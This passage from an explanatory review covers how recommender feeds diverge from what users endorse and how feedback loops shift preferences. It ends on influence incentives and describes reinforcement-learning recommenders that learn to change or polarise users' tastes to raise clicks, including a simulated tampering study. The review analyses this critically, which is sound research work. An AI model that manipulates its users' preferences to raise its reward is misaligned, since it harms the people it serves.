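Even if Ines's tastes stay the same for a month, her viewing log may not reflect what she wants from her evenings. To measure the gap between what people consume and what they endorse, researchers have asked them about single posts, asked them to look back over weeks of use, offered them ways to limit themselves, and estimated how much money their accounts are worth to them. The results differ, partly because the methods measure different things.

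### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each person as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self who share one feed. It introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

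If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, foreseeing what the impulsive self will do there.

Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, while she is still interested;
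- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more;
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness";
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time that one item takes.

While the deliberate self is interested, she gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the items are worth nothing to her and each one costs her W, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Therefore:

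expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes the number of items but not their value. A longer session could mean that q has risen, which is good for Ines as long as v is greater than W, or that p has risen, which is bad for her.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ines watches 10 videos on purpose, each worth 1 more to her than anything else she could be doing, for a total of 10. She then watches 30 more on impulse, at −0.5 each. Her consumption has quadrupled, and the total has dropped to 10 − 15 = −5. (In the formulas, v = 1.5, W = 0.5, q = 0.9 and p is about 0.97.)

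In the model, Ines would foresee the −5 and stay away. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more tempting and changes nothing else.

| Average videos watched on impulse | Videos per session | Value to Ines | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Opens the app |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | Opens the app |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | Only just opens the app |
| 30 | 40 if she came | −5 if she came | Quits |

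The platform would see her sessions triple in length and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the most engaging feed that a person will still use is worth zero to them. Real people may misjudge their self-control, and so could keep coming back to a feed worth −5 to them.

Engagement and value can rise together for a while if tempting videos are also better videos. If the value of each video rises by half a point as p goes from 0 to 1, Ines's total rises from 10 to about 12.3 when she watches around two videos on impulse. It then falls, reaching zero when she watches about 30 on impulse.

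Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that if a platform's most engaging content is not its most valuable, then either it is more moreish than the most valuable content, or it holds the deliberate self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case, which requires no impulse, is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a company that maximises engagement will come close to maximising value.

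The model is theoretical and uses no data. It assumes that people's tastes are fixed, that every item is drawn from the same distribution, and that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, which the dispute about reflective judgement hasn't settled. But it also assumes that the company wants only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain the gap. The company goes wrong because it treats session length as a measure of satisfaction, and it needs other information to do better.

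### Asking about single posts

The most direct check is to show people what the ranking chose for them and ask whether they wanted it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in shuffled order. Among other questions, the survey asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, with the options yes, no or indifferent.

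Overall, tweets from the engagement ranking scored very slightly higher than those from the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually spread). But the engagement ranking's political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower and expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking.

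Averaged over everything, participants were mildly in favour of what their feeds showed them, so these results don't support the popular claim that people dislike it. The gap appeared in politics. The chronological list is also a weak baseline because it isn't ranked for quality, so a near tie with it doesn't show how far the engagement ranking falls short of a feed that people would really like. The algorithm also influences the chronological list, since people find some of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

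Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the engagement feed did. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore be calmer but show them little from their political opponents.

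The result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring those less hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They also cite a Facebook study that found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may want to see more of their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, the survey measured their preference correctly, but satisfying it harms public life in a way that individual ratings don't measure.

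Khambatta and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or the preferences they would ideally have. In a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, more often thought their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more. A company that compared the two versions by clicks alone would have chosen the one its users valued less.

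This result is open to doubt because the same attitude could shape both the ideals people state and how they later rate their time. A person who thinks she ought to read serious articles will say so when asked about her ideals, and may then report that an hour spent reading them was worthwhile, whether or not she enjoyed it or learned anything. The higher willingness to pay makes this explanation somewhat less likely, especially if people have to hand over the money.

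Item surveys have other faults. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. Of their participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is tiring, and it makes people attend to posts they would normally scroll past. The wording of the questions also matters. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points to decades of psychological research showing that people often know what they like without knowing how they came to like it. It is therefore safer to ask Ines whether she wants more videos like this one than to ask why she watched it.

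Above all, surveys about individual items are poor at detecting excess. Ines might sincerely endorse each of forty restoration videos and still wish she had stopped at ten.

### Asking people to look back

A look-back survey covers a whole session or several weeks, so it can pick up that kind of regret. In the two-selves model, a person wants 1/(1 − q) items and consumes p/(1 − p) more. If Ines meant to watch 10 videos and watched 30, the 20 extra are an estimate of how moreish the feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making minimal regret the goal, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret but may be missing something good.

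They also suggest plotting satisfaction against session length. As sessions get longer, satisfaction must eventually fall if p is greater than q, meaning that impulse outlasts interest, and must eventually rise if q is greater than p. A curve that rises and then falls suggests content that is valuable but hard to stop consuming. Ines's sessions would produce this shape with the numbers in the table.

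In 2020, as part of a larger experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked about 2,000 American adults whether they had used their phones too much, too little or about the right amount over the past three weeks, and how much they would ideally have changed their use (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Their later paper (*Digital addiction*, 2026) reports that about 42% wanted no change, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. A platform's average gap between actual and ideal use could therefore hide a large gap for two in five users and almost none for another two in five.

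Self-reports can overstate the gap between what people consume and what they endorse, because it is easy to say that one spends too long on the phone, and many people think saying so reflects well on them. People also forget how long they spent and what they had intended. Self-reports can also understate the gap, since a person who is embarrassed by three hours of videos may decide afterwards that she had needed the rest.

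Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than logs do. A larger sample reduces random error but can't correct for the bias that arises when some kinds of people are less likely to answer. People who are enjoying a video will often dismiss a pop-up survey, and people who have deleted the app in disgust will never see it.

### Letting people tie their own hands

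Researchers can test whether people mean what they say about cutting down by offering them a commitment device, a tool for restricting their own later choices. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, every participant installed an Android app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of being watched, the researchers let only some participants, chosen at random, set daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override it.

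In an experiment that gave participants a tool for limiting their own phone use, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks, though nobody paid them to do so. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used their phones 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that all of their screen time reflected what they wanted, since people with no self-control problem have no reason to pay for limits on their own phone use.

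The limits also provide evidence on whether people merely gave flattering answers. People who said they wanted to cut down, or who scored higher on survey measures of addiction, showed more demand for commitment and benefited more from the limits. Their answers were therefore informative, though this does not establish that the number of minutes they named was right.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, which is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the limits. The difference comes from habit. If using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow, removing self-control problems for good should reduce use more than a few weeks of limits does. In a separate treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes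 below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes below in the next three. The 22 minutes are a direct experimental result, but the 48-minute estimate also depends on a model's assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

The 31% is an average over people who differ widely. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People may still be better off with social media than without it. The researchers estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users, and cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and $300 billion of value a year. Reported well-being also rose only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations for people paid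 to cut down, mostly from better concentration, and by 0.04 for those with limits, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2025 study that they cite, people who left Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks gained about 0.05 standard deviations.

Commitment devices can understate or overstate the gap. They miss people who don't realise that they have a problem. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 4%, even after the researchers reminded people of their recent use. Some people also accept a commitment because a researcher seems to want them to, or because they don't understand the offer. Allcott and colleagues think this is unlikely in their study because participants set and kept limits for 12 weeks instead of signing up once. However, the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched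 their stated ideals, and they expect a limit feature buried in a settings menu to have less effect.

The participants were also volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across every platform. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. Today's figure for a feed of short videos could be well above 31% or below it.

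A thirty-minute time limit can show that Ines wants less of the app, but not which videos she would drop, because it cuts off videos she would have valued as well as ones she would have regretted.

### Putting a price on leaving

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking people how much money they would need to give it up. The usual procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. A student names the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she deactivates and receives the drawn price. If she overstates her figure, she may miss a payment she would have accepted, and if she understates it, she may have to deactivate for less than she wanted.

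*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) used this method with more than 1,000 American college students and varied who else would deactivate. In the first scenario, the student would deactivate alone. In the second, all the other participating students at her university would be paid to deactivate too. In the third, she stated how much she would pay, or would have to be paid, for all participants to deactivate, including her. The researchers told participants that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at the university could be recruited.

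The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives later figures for TikTok. Students valued four weeks of access at $55 on average if everyone else stayed, and at $39 if the network shrank. But users would pay an average of $24 to have the platform deactivated for everyone on their campus, themselves included. With non-users included, the average rose to $43. Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, with the same conclusion for TikTok and Instagram, that students value access to each platform but would rather it didn't exist.

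These positions are consistent. If all of Ines's friends are on TikTok, leaving by herself would cut her off from them, and the $55 partly measures how much she would dislike that. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they would rather do without, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether students gave a negative number because they enjoy condemning technology companies or because of how the question was worded. They repeated the exercise with navigation and map apps, which people don't use to keep up with their friends, and the collective valuation stayed large and positive. Students also seem to have taken the mass deactivation seriously. For Instagram, they put its chance of happening at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

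The price measure makes it harder to blame the recommender system. Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on a lapse of self-control, and a purely chronological TikTok could trap people in the same way if their friends were on it. Moving from individual to collective deactivation shifts the average user's valuation by $79 over four weeks, whereas Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at less than $5 over three. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and apps, but it suggests that even if a company fixed its ranking completely, many of its users could still wish the product would disappear.

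Prices are an imperfect measure too. Fifty dollars means more to a poor student than to a rich one, so averages give extra weight to richer people. College students are also unusually exposed to what their friends are doing, and the value of an app depends on which apps other people use. In a follow-up experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that other social apps gained more value when a proposed ban would remove TikTok for everyone than when a person gave it up alone. Any price for TikTok therefore depends on the circumstances, including which alternatives people's friends would be using.

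### Estimating the gap on one platform

Someone inside a company, or a researcher with its cooperation, could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. Choose the comparison first. Assign people at random to the current ranking or to a specific alternative, such as a chronological feed or a ranking with different weights. Without an alternative, a finding that people want 70% of what they see is neither good nor bad news about the ranking.

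2. Draw the sample from everybody who used the platform at the start of the study, and keep contacting those who leave. For each person, pick a few posts at random from everything that the system showed, including posts that the person skipped, and ask whether they want more like them. A few questions each, spread over several days, will reduce fatigue.

3. Follow up the people who don't answer. Suppose that 30% of people respond, and that they reject 40% of their posts. If the other 70% would have rejected nothing, the true figure is 12%, and if they would have rejected everything, it is 82%. More pop-ups won't narrow that range. So pay a random sample of the silent group enough that nearly all of them reply. If they reject 20%, the estimate becomes (30% × 40%) + (70% × 20%) = 26%.

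4. Ask people before a session how long they mean to stay, and ask some of them afterwards whether they are glad that they stayed as long as they did. Plot satisfaction against session length for each type of content, since a feed may be harmless for science videos and hard to leave for celebrity gossip.

5. Offer a random group daily limits that start the next day and are difficult to override. Suppose that average use is 60 minutes, people say they want 42, and the group with limits falls to 51. The survey gap is 18 minutes and the commitment gap is 9. Some of the difference may be flattering answers, and some may be people who overuse the app without realising it or who found the limits too crude. Report both figures.

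6. If people seem to stay because their friends do, make a priced offer to whole groups, such as a campus or a sports club, as well as to individuals. Keep this result apart from the others, because a change to the ranking may not affect it.

7. Measure the content of a better-liked feed as well as its ratings, since ratings alone would not have revealed the missing political opponents in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

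Researchers should repeat the analysis for each topic and for the heaviest users. They should limit the main comparison to a few weeks and collect some ratings before it begins. Over a longer period, the feeds may change what people like, and the two groups would then differ in their tastes as well as in the feeds they are judging.

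## Modelling how preferences adapt to recommendations

Several groups have built mathematical models of how people's tastes and a recommender system change in response to each other. In the models below, people make all the content, so any narrowing has to come from the audience, the recommender system or both.

### An illustration with two topics

In this invented example, Ines watches only restoration and cooking videos. Let x be her interest in restoration, from 0 (none) to 1 (she wants nothing else). The system gives restoration a share f(x) of her feed, and her interest then moves a tenth of the way towards that share:

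new x = 0.9x + 0.1f(x)

A system that favours whatever she already prefers might use this rule:

f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

At x = 0.55, the rule gives restoration 60% of the feed. That share is higher than Ines's current preference for restoration, so her preference rises, and the rule gives restoration an even larger share in the next round.

| Rounds | Ines starts at 0.55 | Ines starts at 0.45 |
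|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If Ines starts at exactly 0.5, half of her feed is restoration and nothing changes, so 0.5 is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Near 0.5, f(x) rises by 2 for each unit that x rises, so the new x rises by 0.9 + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1, and any small departure from 0.5 grows by about 10% a round. Near 0 and 1, the new x rises by only 0.9 for each unit that x rises, so small departures shrink and Ines drifts back to where she was.

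Now suppose the system shows restoration in proportion to her interest, so that f(x) = x. The new x is then 0.9x + 0.1x, which equals x, so she stays at 0.55 or wherever else she started. If something outside the feed moves her to 0.7, she stays there too, because the feed neither amplifies the change nor reverses it.

The ranking determines whether Ines leaves the middle, while how impressionable she is affects only how fast she does so. If she moved a fraction w of the way towards the feed instead of a tenth, the slope at 0.5 would be 1 + w(f′ − 1), where f′ is the steepness of the showing rule at that point. This slope is above 1 whenever f′ is above 1, for any positive w. With w at a tenth, a system that showed only her preferred topic would take her from 0.55 to 0.84 in ten rounds.

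Lankireddy and colleagues similarly conclude from their fuller model that algorithms which mostly exploit what they have already learned, and explore little, can polarise people's preferences.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that alter what they predict. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, credit Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the name in 2020. In this field, a model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would predict better when each is judged on the data it helps to produce.

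The two-topic example shows the difference. Suppose Ines picks restoration over cooking with probability x, and the system predicts this probability. At x = 0.5 it correctly predicts 50%, so retraining changes nothing and the model is stable in this sense, even though the slightest nudge would send Ines away from 0.5. But because each choice turns out to be 0 or 1, the average squared error is 0.25, the highest for any x. At x = 1 the system predicts restoration every time and is always right. If accuracy is the goal, the system does better when Ines has only one interest.

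However, the company measures accuracy, which can be perfect even if Ines ends up with preferences she would have found dreary at the start. Depending on where she started, she could end up wanting only restoration or only cooking, and both states are stable and perfectly predictable.

Performative prediction is very general, which limits what it can explain about feeds. According to Dean and Morgenstern, much of the work assumes that people react to the current model with no memory of earlier ones, although some extensions add memory. The framework also leaves out the step from a prediction to a recommendation, which is f in the two-topic example and determines the outcome there.

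### When interest grows without limit

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens to a person's interest in one item if the system never stops showing it. They represent interest by a number μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. In the simplest version it follows this rule:

next μ = (1 + k)μ + b

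Here k is the strength of the feedback from present interest to future interest, and b is a constant push. The equilibrium is −b/k, and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 + k. If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from the equilibrium, either up or down. Near 0.5, the two-topic example behaves like this with k = 0.1. If k is between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks, and interest settles however often the item appears. If k is below −2, interest swings from one side of the equilibrium to the other, further each time.

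People are less regular than this, so Jiang and colleagues also let each step be partly random. They call a person's interests strongly degenerate if the distance from their starting point eventually passes every limit and stays beyond it, and weakly degenerate if the distance passes every limit but may shrink again in between.

Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. An interest that was equally likely to go up or down at each step would qualify, as would one that usually returned to normal but could be taken any distance by a long enough run of steps in one direction. Weak degeneracy on its own is therefore no great cause for alarm. Strong degeneracy has stricter conditions: steps must have a maximum size, and once interest is far enough from the middle,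 the average step must move it further out by at least some fixed amount.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user with 100 items, of which the system showed five per round for 5,000 rounds. A click moved her interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders:

- one that knew which interests would grow fastest, and chose those items;
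- one that knew her current interests exactly;
- two that learned from clicks and sometimes tried unfamiliar items;
- one that chose at random.

The simulated user's interests became extreme with all five recommenders, in that order of speed. With every recommender except the random one, the items shown and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. This happened faster when the recommender had better information about her. Showing items at random also made her interests extreme, though much more slowly, because the simulation assumed that any exposure reinforces itself.

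New items helped only if the system recommended them. When the pool of items kept growing, the random recommender and the two that explored could stop the user's drift to extremes, though one of them needed the pool to grow in proportion to time. The two that had full information about the user from the start kept recommending the same items and still drove her to extremes.

The model has two weaknesses, both acknowledged in the paper. Nobody can observe interests directly, and the model treats items as independent, so in the model an evening of axe restoration does not change Ines's interest in knives.

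### When liking one item affects similar items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to the assumption of independence, because recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to others. They instead model matrix factorisation, in which the system describes each item by a list of features x and each person by a list u of how much she values those features. The system multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results to get a score s. The predicted probability that she will like the item is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). The system shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts u after each response.

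In their model, people always run slightly ahead of the prediction:

real chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ is between 0 and 1, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result a valid probability. The drift r is largest for moderate opinions and shrinks as opinions become firmer. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that Ines will like a video, but the real chance is 79%. Because she likes more videos than predicted, the system raises the score, which raises the real chance too. By a score of 2 the predicted and real chances are nearly equal, at 88% and 89%. Negative scores work the same way in reverse, with the real chance always below the prediction.

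Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in enough directions, this loop has only one equilibrium, at u = 0, where Ines is indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, u gets longer every round, so the loop never settles there. If the features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero, so likes and dislikes both grow stronger. The proof does not establish how fast this happens. In simulations starting from real film and song ratings, the predicted chances moved towards 0 or 1.

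The model's weak point is its equation for the person, which ties Ines's real preference to the system's estimate of it. When her nephew watches restoration videos on her tablet, the system's score for restoration rises, so in the model Ines's own liking for restoration rises too, although she never saw the videos. The model cannot distinguish a change in the estimate from a preference shift because it assumes that they move together.

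The paper also reports a three-week test in which Facebook cut the ranking scores of mildly sexual videos by 90% for about 37,000 users who had been seeing many of them. Those users liked, commented and otherwise interacted up to 2% more than a control group. This suggests that the ranking had been showing them more of these videos than suited them, but the test did not measure whether their tastes had changed.

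### Attraction, repulsion and boredom

In the model by Dean and Morgenstern, people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. A preference p and an item q are arrows of length 1 in a space of features. Their product p·q runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the person likes the item. After she sees it, her preference becomes

p + h(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where h is how impressionable she is. If p·q is positive, the arrow turns towards the item. If p·q is negative, it turns away, so showing people things they dislike hardens the dislike.

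When the system shows the same item for ever, the arrow ends up pointing straight at it or directly away from it, depending only on whether Ines liked it at the start. Suppose she begins with a faint liking of 0.17 for restoration, and h is 0.1. Her liking rises to 0.76 after 20 videos and 0.99 after 40. The system can therefore please her easily by picking anything she mildly likes and repeating it, and the total satisfaction it loses compared with a perfect recommender never exceeds a fixed amount.

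If a platform gives each person the closest match from a limited catalogue, everyone whose tastes are near a given item converges on it, and the small differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It can happen without polarisation, which concerns the whole population. Polarisation can also occur without personalisation. Earlier work with the same update rule found that if everyone sees the same items, even randomly chosen ones, people's preferences split into two opposite camps.

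Dean and Morgenstern then change the goal, and reward the system for keeping people's preferences as they were. Always showing each person the item closest to their taste fails, because it keeps pulling their taste towards that item, but a random mixture of items can work. If Ines's taste lies midway between restoration and cooking, and the two aren't too far apart, showing each half the time pulls her in both directions, and her taste stays near the middle with high probability. Proportional showing does something similar in the two-topic example. The result requires that the system knows her initial taste, that the catalogue has suitable items around it, and that she becomes less impressionable over time. The goal also has the same problem as others that judge everything by a person's initial taste, since Ines never comes to like jazz even if she would have been glad to.

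All of these models leave out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, and point out that boredom reverses the feedback. The two-topic example shows how much this matters. If seeing restoration pushes Ines away from it by the same tenth, the rule becomes

new x = 1.1x − 0.1f(x)

With the same steep f as before, the slope at 0.5 is now 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so she drifts back to the middle from 0.55 or 0.45. Changing one sign in the assumption about people reverses the outcome, even though the ranking rule is the same. Real people probably show both effects, binging on a topic for a month and then dropping it.

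### Similar behaviour without changed tastes

People's behaviour can converge even when their tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users for whom the value of every item was fixed. Each round, a user chose one new item based on how much she expected to like it and its place in the list. An item in tenth place counted about 16% as much as the same item in first place.

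The researchers measured the similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. They compared this with the similarity under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values, because some similarity is desirable. If Ines and her neighbour both love restoration, they should watch many of the same videos.

When the recommenders trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly more similar than ideal and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained every round on the choices they had influenced, similarity rose steadily above the ideal level, with no matching gain in value to users. This happened with recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, social connections and matrix factorisation, but not with random ones. The users who did worst compared with the ideal tended to be those whose behaviour had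 converged most on their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes, whom a simplified model describes badly, may be harmed more.

A company that sees its users' logs growing more alike cannot conclude that their tastes are converging, because the system may be steering people with different tastes to the same items.

### Individual and collective diversity

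Recommenders can broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what people consume as a group. If a shop's system introduces every customer to the same five products, all new to them, each customer's basket becomes more varied but total sales become more concentrated.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations that started from real Amazon purchases. The extra individual variety came mainly from medium and heavy buyers. Four months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reinterpreted the finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music service Last.fm, with eight recommenders that retrained every month. They varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1, where the adoption rate is the probability that a person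 picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few items. At the end of the two years, people who followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, though the difference was clear on Last.fm and only slight on Amazon. Taken together, however, Amazon customers' purchases mostly became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Average similarity between Amazon customers more than doubled under three of the recommenders, while on Last.fm it rose by at most 15%.

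In both datasets, however, individual diversity fell over the two years at every adoption rate. Heavier use of recommendations made people's consumption more varied at the start but did not prevent the decline. A platform that compared heavy and light users at a single moment could therefore conclude that its system was broadening people's habits while both groups' habits were narrowing.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop. But individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The rule for independent choices is probably also responsible. Of the items a simulated person considers, 40% are ones she has often bought before, 40% are generally popular, and only 20% are new to her. Past favourites keep returning, so consumption narrows even without recommendations.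 The formula that scores these items includes their popularity, the person's general habits and random noise, but not whether a particular item suits her. Barlacchi and colleagues call this a structured null model, which is a reasonable baseline but a limited account of people's preferences.

The individual measure covers only items that a person has consumed at least once, so someone who buys only coffee and batteries, ten times each, scores as perfectly diverse. On Last.fm, the apparent gain in variety under one recommender came from people spreading their listening more evenly over music they already played.

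The study does not test whether generative recommenders narrow consumption less than sequential ones, because none of its eight recommenders generates item codes or predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones. The two-topic example suggests that the answer depends on how steeply each system favours what a person already prefers, which could be steep or shallow for either kind.

### Why a simulation cannot show that real preferences move

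Suppose a platform finds that Ines and thousands of others watch a narrower range of videos each month. Jiang and colleagues' model could reproduce this narrowing because, in it, exposure strengthens interest. Chaney and colleagues' model could reproduce it with tastes that never change, and Barlacchi and colleagues' with people who ignore the recommender. Reproducing the narrowing in a simulation therefore doesn't show which process caused it.

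Simulations that start from real data still rely on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. Kalimeris and colleagues took initial preferences from real film ratings, and Barlacchi and colleagues used real purchase histories, but from the first simulated round, the researchers' equations determined people's responses. A simulation whose equations make people like what they see cannot show whether real people would.

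The models are still useful for deciding what to measure. In the two-topic example, the outcome depends on how steeply the feed favours what people already prefer, and on whether exposure to a topic makes people like it more or less. A company can calculate the steepness from its own system, but it cannot get the effect of exposure from ordinary logs, because the people who saw the most restoration videos are mostly those who already liked restoration. To measure that effect, the company has to give similar people different feeds, then check what they want without the feed selecting videos for them.

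## Checking whether a system gains by changing its users

A feed can change what Ines wants even if nothing in its training rewards the change. In the two-topic example, the ranking rule favoured whichever topic she currently preferred, and her interest moved further towards that topic. This drift was a by-product, because the rule used only her present interest and at every point would have picked the same videos even if her tastes were fixed.

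Some recommender systems change their users only as a by-product of how they rank items. Others have an influence incentive, meaning that their training objective gives a higher score for changing users. Anyone trying to fix a feedback loop needs to know which kind of drift it has. A company can often reduce by-product drift by adjusting the ranking rule, for example by making it less steep. If the objective rewards the change, better training tends to make the drift worse, because a better optimiser finds more ways to raise its score by changing users.

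### How a count of plays can reward a change in taste

Suppose a platform trains its recommender to maximise how many of the next 30 videos Ines plays. She plays half of the restoration and cooking videos that it offers. She plays only 20% of celebrity gossip, but ten gossip videos would be enough to hook her, and after that she would play 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

If the system keeps showing Ines her usual videos, the expected number of plays is 15. If it shows her only gossip videos, the expected number is (10 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.9) = 20. The objective therefore favours turning Ines into a gossip fan, although nobody at the company intended that.

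Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward, can find this plan without an explicit model of her tastes. The system has to vary its recommendations to learn, so by chance some users get a run of gossip early on. They skip most of it, but their totals over 30 videos are higher than other users'. Training makes the choices that preceded a high total more likely, including the early gossip. More users then get gossip early on, and the pattern in the data becomes clearer. A system that counted only the next play would never learn to show gossip early, because 20% is less than 50%.

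As with Bob and Diana, the same numbers could describe a change that Ines would welcome, such as a new taste for jazz.

### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to trace a recommender's incentive to change its users. A recommendation can raise the reward in the intended way, because the user likes the article and clicks on it. It can also raise the reward by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks that the objective also counts. This second route works even though the system never observes the opinions.

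Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect people's opinions and would earn more by doing so. A trained system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. By this definition, the two-topic rule does not exploit tampering, however much it changes Ines's preferences.

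In their simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and earns a point for each click. For each source, it records only how many articles it has recommended and how many the user clicked. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Whenever this user gets a right-wing article, the chance of clicking left-wing ones is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not react.

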